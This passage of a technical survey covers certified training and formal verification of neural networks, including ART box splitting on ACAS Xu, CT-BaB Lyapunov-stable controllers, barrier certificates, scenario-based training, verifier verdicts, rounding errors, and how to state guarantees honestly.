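4. Take the k boxes with the highest bounds. Score each coordinate by the derivative of the bound with respect to the box's limits, multiplied by the box's width, and halve the box along the coordinate with the highest score.

The losses are never negative, so a sum of zero proves the property on every box. Each box counts equally, whatever its size, so cutting a difficult box in two tends to give that part of the region more weight in the next update.

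Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object. The inputs are the object's speed v, from 0 to 5, and its angle θ, from 0.5 to 2.5. The score for "report" must exceed the score for "ignore" throughout this box. Before training, the interval bound on the lead of "ignore" over "report" is 11.875. Cutting the box into quarters lowers the highest bound to 9.125. The true maximum lead is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5, so the network violates the property and its weights have to change. After 11 iterations, ART had 76 boxes and a loss of zero.

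Much of the slack in this example comes from bounding the two scores separately. Merging the subtraction into the last layer, as described for bounds through a formula, would lower the bound on the uncut box to 8.875 with almost no extra computation. That is tighter than the bound obtained by cutting the box into quarters.

The main experiment used the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Up to ten safety properties apply to each network, and 36 of the original networks violate at least one. The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled inputs at random and used the original networks' outputs as labels. They trained on linear bounds and allowed up to 5,000 boxes before the first weight update and up to 200 cuts per epoch.

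| Networks | Training | Proved safe | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 originally unsafe | with splitting | 36 | 96.10% |
| | without splitting | 34 | 94.45% |
| 9 originally safe | with splitting | 9 | 96.25% |
| | without splitting | 8 | 94.29% |

Splitting produced three more proofs, improved accuracy by almost two percentage points, and raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds. But training without it had already produced 42 safe networks, so most of the improvement over the original networks came from training on bounds. On eight representative networks, Lin and colleagues also tried training on random points and on counterexamples from a verifier. Both approaches failed to enforce the properties in most cases.

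ART does not always reach zero loss. For a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, it proved 481 of 500 robustness properties before getting stuck in a local minimum, and the network's accuracy was 96.83%. Without splitting, it proved 420 properties and accuracy was 86.3%.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) reports that ART loses nearly six percentage points of accuracy on ACAS Xu. However, the accuracies it lists, 94.4% and 94.3%, nearly match Lin and colleagues' results without splitting, so they may have been copied from the wrong rows. With splitting, the loss is about four points.

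Leino and colleagues avoid the loss by enforcing the properties when the network runs. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties concern only the order of the scores, so an extra final layer can reorder the scores whenever they violate a property. This layer took about 0.26 milliseconds per input and did not change accuracy on the test points. It can't enforce a limit on an output's value, such as the drone's limit of 0.187.

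### CT-BaB: certifying a controller over its whole range

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies splitting to controllers that must bring a system to rest at a target state, using a method called CT-BaB. "Branch and bound" means cutting a problem into parts and bounding each part.

They train a Lyapunov function V along with the controller. V is a kind of energy that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at every time step, the system converges to the target. The property requires that, for every state x in the box with V(x) below a threshold ρ, V falls by at least this fraction and the next state x′ stays inside the box. The system then converges to the target from any of these states, which together form a region of attraction.

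The property loss is

g(x) = min( ρ − V(x), max(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x), 0) + the distances by which x′ leaves the box ).

The minimum expresses an "or" because a state satisfies the property if it lies outside the region of attraction or if V falls as required. With splitting, a program can prove the first condition on boxes far from the target and the second on boxes near it.

Training proceeds as follows:

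1. Cut the box into a grid with roughly as many cells as a training batch holds, which was 30,000 in the experiments.
2. For each cell, compute a linear upper bound on g, taking the limits of the hidden units from interval bounds. Also run ten steps of PGD inside the cell to look for a violation.
3. Update the weights to reduce the average over cells of max(bound + ε, 0) + λ · max(g at the point found + ε, 0), where ε is a small safety margin.
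4. After the first 100 updates, start splitting at the end of each epoch. Take every cell whose bound is still positive, try halving it along each coordinate in turn, and keep the cut that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
5. Continue for up to 15,000 updates, then pass the network and the final cells to a verifier.

Trying every coordinate takes more computation than ART's score but measures the benefit of each cut directly. In the small network, the output rises fastest along x₁, so a score based on steepness could lead to the wrong cut. For "f ≤ 2.5", halving the square along x₁ gives interval bounds of 2 and 4 and a total clipped loss of 1.5. Halving it along x₂ gives bounds of 3 and 3 and a total loss of 1, so x₂ is the better choice. A second round of cuts along x₂ brings the loss to zero.

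The search term had very little influence. Its weight λ was only 0.0001, and any cell that contains a violation also has a positive bound, so the bound term dominates wherever the search finds a violation.

The loss needs one more term, because the networks could satisfy the property by making V large almost everywhere, which would shrink the region of attraction to almost nothing. At each update, the program draws random states and computes the share with V(x) < ρ. If that share is below a target, it adds a penalty that lowers V.

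### Results on the quadrotor

The hardest test was a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. In the state-feedback version, the controller receives all six state variables. In the output-feedback version, it receives only four distance readings, and another network estimates the state. The property then has eight inputs, four for the state and four for the error in the estimate. Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with an earlier method by Yang and co-authors, which trains on counterexamples and runs the same verifier afterwards.

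| Version | Training | Training time | Verification time | Total time | Volume of the region of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State feedback | counterexamples | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 3.29 |
| | CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h | 54.39 |
| Output feedback | counterexamples | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| | CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With output feedback, verification was 11 times faster and the region of attraction was 164 times larger by volume. In eight dimensions, 164 times the volume corresponds to only about 1.9 times the width in each direction, and the region still fills only about 0.1% of the box. Part of the gain may come from the penalty that enlarges the region, because Yang and co-authors used a different one.

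Training with CT-BaB takes much longer than training on counterexamples. With state feedback, the extra training time exceeds the time saved in verification. Verification also has to reuse the cells from training. In the output-feedback version, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the uncut box instead.

Splitting a region finely takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. For a pendulum with two inputs, the initial grid of 58,080 cells divides each coordinate into about 240 parts. With eight inputs, 44,032 cells allow fewer than four parts per coordinate. Training increased the number of cells to 20.4 million, but a uniform grid of that size would still have only about eight parts per coordinate. The state-feedback version ended with 29 million cells.

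Even so, 6% of the cells in the output-feedback version were still unproved when training ended, and the verifier needed another 2.7 billion boxes to complete the proof. Unlike in ART, the guarantee therefore came from the verifier, which succeeded on all nine systems tested. Controllers trained this way have since become test cases for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included one set in which a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion.

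Shi and colleagues name low dimension as the main limitation. They suggest splitting on the state of hidden units during training, as verifiers often do, instead of only on the inputs.

### Splitting only where the condition applies

Some properties need splitting in only a small part of the region. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train a barrier certificate, a function B that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. It must satisfy three conditions:

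- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every initial state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes B fall.

A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 can then never reach B > 0. The first two conditions need bounds on B over the unsafe set and the initial set. The third applies only on the surface where B = 0, which moves whenever the weights change. At each update, the program therefore splits the state space again, discards every piece where the bounds rule out B = 0, and bounds the rate of change of B on the rest. The loss adds up the violations of all three conditions, and a loss of zero proves the system safe without a separate verifier.

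The method succeeded on all 13 test systems, with ten random starts each. It took 1.1 seconds on average on a system with nine state variables and 1.0 seconds on one with eight. On the eight-variable system, FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in only eight of ten runs. But FOSSIL was faster on a two-variable system with exponential terms, where it took 0.1 seconds and the method took 19.

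Some of these runs succeeded only with finer splitting. For the exponential system and a network with two hidden layers of five units, one round of cuts never produced a valid certificate within 10,000 epochs. Two rounds with the same number of cuts produced a valid certificate in nine of ten runs.

These results show that splitting can be feasible in nine dimensions, but the test is fairly easy because the networks have at most about ten hidden units and the condition on the motion applies only on a surface. The number of boxes grows much faster when a difficult condition must hold throughout the volume.

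### Bounds and samples on the same problems

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) studies such a condition and compares training on bounds with training on random samples. The systems follow stochastic differential equations, in which random noise continually disturbs the motion. The aim is to prove that, with at least a given probability, a system starting in an initial set reaches a goal set before it enters an unsafe set.

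The proof again uses a trained function V. It must be at least 0 everywhere, at most 1 on the initial set and at least β on the unsafe set. Outside the goal and unsafe sets, its expected rate of change must be negative. The system then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 gives 95%. The expected rate of change involves first and second derivatives of V. The program writes it as a larger network with the same weights as V, then computes interval bounds on that network's output.

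Their bound training works as follows:

1. Start from a V trained on samples, and divide the region into cells.
2. For each cell and each condition that applies there, compute the bound and penalise any violation. Add up the penalties and update the weights.
3. At regular intervals, cut the cells with the largest penalties for each condition.
4. Also at regular intervals, merge neighbouring cells that satisfy a condition by a wide margin, to save memory and time.
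5. Stop when the loss is zero.

One theorem shows that, as in ART, all four conditions hold throughout the region if the loss is zero. Conversely, a second theorem shows that if some fixed weights satisfy every condition with a margin, and the bounds become exact as cells shrink, then dividing the region finely enough brings their loss to zero. The second theorem does not show that gradient descent will find such weights, or that the cells will fit in memory.

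The alternative needs no cells. It starts from a trained V and adjusts it with random samples:

1. Fix the controller and every layer of V except the last.
2. Draw N random states and impose the conditions at each of them.
3. Choose the last layer's weights and β so that β is as large as possible.

V and its expected rate of change are both linear in the last layer's weights, so step 3 is a linear program, and the scenario theorem limits the share of states that violate a condition. The theorem would not apply if the program also adjusted the hidden layers or the controller.

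This adjustment is necessary in practice. When Kong and colleagues kept the last layer as it was after ordinary training on samples, at least one sampled state violated a condition in every case, whatever the value of β.

The table compares the two methods. The last five systems are versions of geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows in proportion to the state. The last column gives an upper bound, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, on the share of sampled states that violate a condition.

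| System | Bound training, time | Cells | Scenario training with a million samples, time | Share that may violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 423 s | 9,227 | 30 s | 0.000056 |
| Brownian, 2 | 14 s | 607 | 92 s | 0.00013 |
| Brownian, 3 | 640 s | 7,319 | 93 s | 0.00013 |
| Brownian, 4 | 4,241 s | 61,228 | 31 s | 0.000056 |
| Brownian, 5 | 114,282 s | 342,208 | 31 s | 0.000056 |
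| Brownian, 10 | not attempted | – | 94 s | 0.00013 |

Bound training gives a full guarantee up to five dimensions, but takes almost 32 hours at five. Scenario training takes about a minute and a half in ten dimensions. With 100,000 samples it takes less than ten seconds, but the violating share is ten times larger. Scenario training's time and guarantee depend on the size of the last layer, not on the dimension. The violating share is smaller for the systems with four and five dimensions because their last layers have 16 weights instead of 64.

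The cell counts also show that training on bounds makes a network easier to bound. An earlier method by Neustroev and co-authors trains V on samples and divides the region only after training. It needed 92,911 cells for the two-dimensional Brownian system, about 150 times as many as the method that trains on bounds. It ran out of memory in three dimensions, but it was faster on the pendulum, at 129 seconds.

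Bound training can also train the controller along with V, which the scenario step cannot do. For a model of the XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, it produced a controller with a guaranteed success probability of 95%. Training took almost 23 hours and used 167,411 cells.

The scenario results are weaker than they look. In ten dimensions, the reported success probability is 99.9994%, compared with the 95% that bound training was set to prove, but the 99.9994% holds only if V also satisfies the conditions at the states that the scenario theorem leaves out. The share left out is 0.00013, which in ten dimensions is enough volume for a cube about 40% as wide as the whole region.

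The share is also measured under the sampling distribution, which was not uniform. Kong and colleagues drew 10% of the samples from each of the initial, goal and unsafe sets and 70% from the rest. The violations could all lie in the initial set and fill up to 0.13% of its volume.

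## Checking the trained network and stating what is guaranteed

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so a program can spend minutes or hours on a question that training had to answer in a fraction of a second. The cheapest checks should come first, because a single counterexample settles the question and makes the expensive ones unnecessary:

1. Draw fresh random samples. They reveal gross failures and mistakes in the code for the property, and they limit the volume of any violations.
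2. Run a stronger attack than in training, with more steps, more restarts and an unclipped loss. A second attack with a different loss is also worthwhile.
3. Compute interval and linear bounds over the region. This is the first check that can prove the property.
4. Run a complete verifier with a time limit.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that performs only the second and third checks. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them settles the question. SuperSimple finished ninth of 13 tools.

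A complete verifier goes further by splitting the problem until every part is easy. In the small network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the linear bound of 3 is too high to prove "f ≤ 2.5". A verifier can split on whether the first unit is on:

- If it is off, only the second unit contributes, and its upper line gives f ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2.
- If it is on, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the second unit. With both units on, f = 2x₁, and with only the first on, f = x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2.

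Three cases therefore prove the property. A large network can require billions, which is why the time limit matters.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an attack becomes a complete verifier if you count every failed search for a counterexample as a proof. It would not be sound, because it would also accept false properties whose counterexamples the search missed.

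A sound verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that no counterexample exists in the region. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or memory, or that its bounds were too loose. Even a complete verifier can return "unknown" if it has a time limit.

A proof is harder to check than a counterexample, so users usually have to trust the verifier. When two tools disagree in the competition, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

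Some tools report "proved" on weaker evidence. SobolBox samples the region, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if the output range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, SobolBox had 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had none and settled 2,575 cases. Another entrant, NNV, includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

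A report should give the number of cases with each verdict, along with the time limit and the hardware. Leaving out the unknown cases can be misleading, as in Flinkow and colleagues' earlier comparison of differentiable logics. They trained MNIST classifiers to keep the correct class's score at 3 or more for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Auto-PGD found no violation in the DL2 network or the fuzzy-logic network. They then ran the complete verifier Marabou on 500 test images, with a limit of 30 seconds each, and reported the share proved after excluding the images that timed out.

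| Training | Reported share | Proved, of 500 | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 20.51% | 73 | 283 | 144 |
| Fuzzy logic | 9.22% | 27 | 266 | 207 |

Of all 500 images, the property holds for between 14.6% and 43.4% with DL2, and for between 5.4% and 46.8% with the fuzzy logic. DL2's reported share is more than twice the fuzzy logic's, but the unknown cases could reverse that ranking.

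A longer time limit reduces the number of unknown cases, but with diminishing returns. Kaulen and colleagues identified the same best networks on TinyImageNet with a limit of 250 seconds per image as with 1,000 seconds. They argue that research on certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more cases.

### What a training loss of zero proves

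Suppose the property loss is clipped at zero and has reached exactly zero for the final weights. What follows depends on how the program computed it:

| Training method | What a loss of zero proves |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | the property holds at the sampled points |
| PGD | the property holds at the points the search returned |
| Interval or linear bounds | the property holds throughout every region used in training |
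| Bounds on boxes that cover a region | the property holds throughout that region |
| SABR | the property holds in the small box around the point found |
| CC-IBP or Exp-IBP | the property holds at the point found |
| MTL-IBP with α above zero | the same as for interval bounds |

Unlike the other mixed losses, the clipped MTL-IBP loss is zero only when its interval term is zero. Networks trained with a small α rarely reach zero loss in practice, so they still need a verifier.

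After training, the program should recompute every bound with the final weights, the full-sized region and batch normalisation set as it will be in use. A zero loss in the training log does not prove the property, even with sound bounds, because the log combines losses from many batches and the weights changed after each one. With cross-entropy, the threshold of log 2 applies to each example, since an average below log 2 can include examples above it.

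The choice of logic also affects what the loss tells us, even at a single point. The smooth "or" in Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) can give a negative loss when neither condition holds, for example about −0.04 when p = 5 and both are violated by 0.1. Capucci and colleagues prove that every value of the QLL loss has a logical meaning, but only for formulas without quantifiers such as "for all".

For a property of one fixed region, such as the drone's limit or an ACAS Xu rule, zero loss computed from sound bounds proves that the property holds throughout the region. Robustness is different because every image has its own region. Zero loss on all 60,000 MNIST training images would prove robustness around those images but not around any others. Verifying the test images has the same limitation, as Flinkow and colleagues note, because new images have regions that haven't been checked.

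Certified accuracy on test images is a statistical estimate for new images from the same source. If a verifier succeeds on about half of 100 randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points. With 10,000 images, it is about one percentage point. An operator can also bound the network's outputs over a region around each new image as it arrives. This can prove that the prediction is the same throughout the region, but not that it is correct.

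A proof also covers only the property as written. For example, proving that the correct class's score stays above 3 does not guarantee a correct prediction, because the network could give every class a score above 3. Similarly, a network can satisfy a rule of the form "if A, then B" by making A false. Flinkow and colleagues saw this with their CIFAR-10 rules about cats, dogs and frogs. With Łukasiewicz logic, 97.07% of the points found by Auto-PGD satisfied the rules, but prediction accuracy fell to 18.66% because the network had learned to give low scores even to the correct class. Ordinary accuracy is therefore worth reporting, along with how often A is true.

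### Rounding errors

The proofs so far treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims and to build networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong answers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations inside the certified regions around test inputs and recommends interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up.

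Rounding outwards makes the bounds sound for the real-valued network. The deployed network can still behave differently, because its result depends on the precision and order of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in theory but contain hidden switches, which use such differences to cause misbehaviour on particular hardware or software. None of the verifiers they tested detected the switches.

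For a network from a trusted source, the more likely problem is a bound or a counterexample very close to the limit. In the 2025 competition, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth raised SobolBox's count of incorrect results from 55 to 437. Such a tolerance changes the property, so one tool could correctly prove the original while another correctly refuted the relaxed version. Ladner and colleagues therefore removed the tolerance for inputs. A counterexample whose output misses a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

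Proving a slightly stricter property, such as f ≤ 0.1869 instead of f ≤ 0.187, leaves a margin for rounding error. The margin must exceed the largest error that rounding can cause in the deployed network. Any counterexample should also be tested on the software and hardware that will run the network.

### Attacks and proofs on the same networks

Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments with QLL show how much the results of an attack and a verifier can differ. They compared QLL with DL2, STL, four fuzzy logics (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager) and ordinary training. Besides MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used 340 photographs of dice, each with three visible faces. Opposite faces are never visible together, so one property requires the network to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair.

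Each network had two small convolutional layers and was trained for 100 epochs, with five random seeds per setting. Auto-PGD used 20 steps and two restarts on the clothing and digit images, and 30 steps and three restarts on the dice. Marabou then checked a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. Even for networks this small, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

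The paper's main results table gives only the attack that uses each network's own training loss, except for ordinary networks, which have no such loss. The appendix gives the results of the attack that uses the QLL loss. The table below compares both attacks with Marabou's verdicts for four properties. The attack columns give the share of test images on which the search found no violation. The refuted share is what remains after subtracting the proved and unknown shares.

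| Property and largest change | Training | Attack, own loss | Attack, QLL loss | Proved | Unknown | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: correct class scores highest, 0.2 | Ordinary | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| | DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| | STL | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| | QLL | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% |
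| MNIST: correct score at least 0.7, 0.1 | DL2 | 100% | 62.7% | 24.2% | 29.2% | 46.6% |
| | QLL | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST: no confusion of clothing with footwear, 0.1 | DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| | QLL | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Dice: exactly one of each opposite pair, 4/255 | DL2 | 90.0% | 34.1% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| | QLL | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7% | 5.9% | 79.4% |

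QLL has the highest proved share for each of these properties, tied with STL on the second, which is a single comparison. On another dice property, which only forbids predicting two opposite faces together, QLL's best setting reached 82.9% and STL's reached 82.4%. QLL therefore has a clear advantage on only some properties.

### Why the attack and the verifier disagree

The Gödel networks on MNIST resisted their own attack on 94.7% of images, yet Marabou proved robustness for none. Only 0.4% of cases were undecided and the rest had counterexamples, which suggests that the gap came from a weak attack rather than from the verifier failing to decide.

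Gödel's flat loss made the attack hardly better than random sampling, since random points satisfied the property 95.3% of the time.

The networks were also fragile. At half the radius, Marabou still proved none of the cases and refuted about 84% of them, much the same as for ordinary networks. This was probably because training had relied on the same weak search.

For the DL2 networks required to keep the correct score at 0.7 or more, DL2's own attack found no violations, while Marabou refuted 46.6% of cases and left 29.2% undecided. A longer time limit might turn some of the undecided cases into proofs, but the refuted cases are real failures that the attack missed.

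A verifier and an attack can complement each other. For the QLL networks on MNIST, the verifier Marabou proved robustness for 46.0% of images, refuted it for 24.0%, and left the other 30% undecided. The Auto-PGD attack found violations on about 32% of images, so roughly 8 of those 30 percentage points are probably violations, and about 22 remain undecided. The comparison is approximate because Marabou was run on only a subset of the images.

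The proved share for these networks also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points, as did the unknown share, with 28.8. The share that survived the attack had a standard deviation of only 4.0 points, so networks that looked similarly robust under attack differed greatly in how much could be proved. DL2's 10.4% has a standard deviation of 21.6 points, which would fit one network at about 49% and four near zero.

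On the dice, even the QLL attack missed many violations. It found none on about half the images, but Marabou refuted the property in 79.4% of cases, so it can hold in at most about 21%. Close agreement between two attacks, as in the QLL rows, therefore doesn't show that either is reliable.

Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative because the networks, data sets and properties are too small and simple to represent real applications. They can't fully explain why QLL performs well, and they have no theorem showing that a low loss after training guarantees the property. They used the same settings for every logic, so tuning each separately could change the ranking.

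### How to word the claim

An honest claim names the check, its settings and what remains open. The following examples use illustrative numbers:

- Random sampling: "After training, we drew 10,000 new points uniformly from the region and found no violation. With 95% confidence, the property fails on at most 0.03% of the region's volume. Violations may still exist."
- Gradient search: "Auto-PGD with 100 steps and 80 restarts, using an unclipped loss, found no violation in the region. This does not prove that there is none."
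- Sound bounds on a fixed region: "Linear bounds on the final weights prove that the output is at most 0.187 for every input in this box, assuming exact arithmetic."
- Certified or mixed training on images: "With 30 seconds per image, the verifier proved robustness for 46 of 100 randomly chosen test images, refuted it for 24 and reached no verdict on 30. The proofs cover only the regions around those 46 images. For new images, 46% is an estimate of how often the verifier would succeed, with a margin of about ten percentage points."
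- Region splitting: "The verifier proved the property on every box, and the boxes together cover the whole region." If some boxes are unproved: "The verifier proved the property on boxes that cover 94% of the region's volume. We make no claim about the rest."
- Training on scenario samples: "With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions fail for at most 0.013% of states drawn from our sampling distribution. We have not proved them for every state, so the safety guarantee that depends on them is not established."
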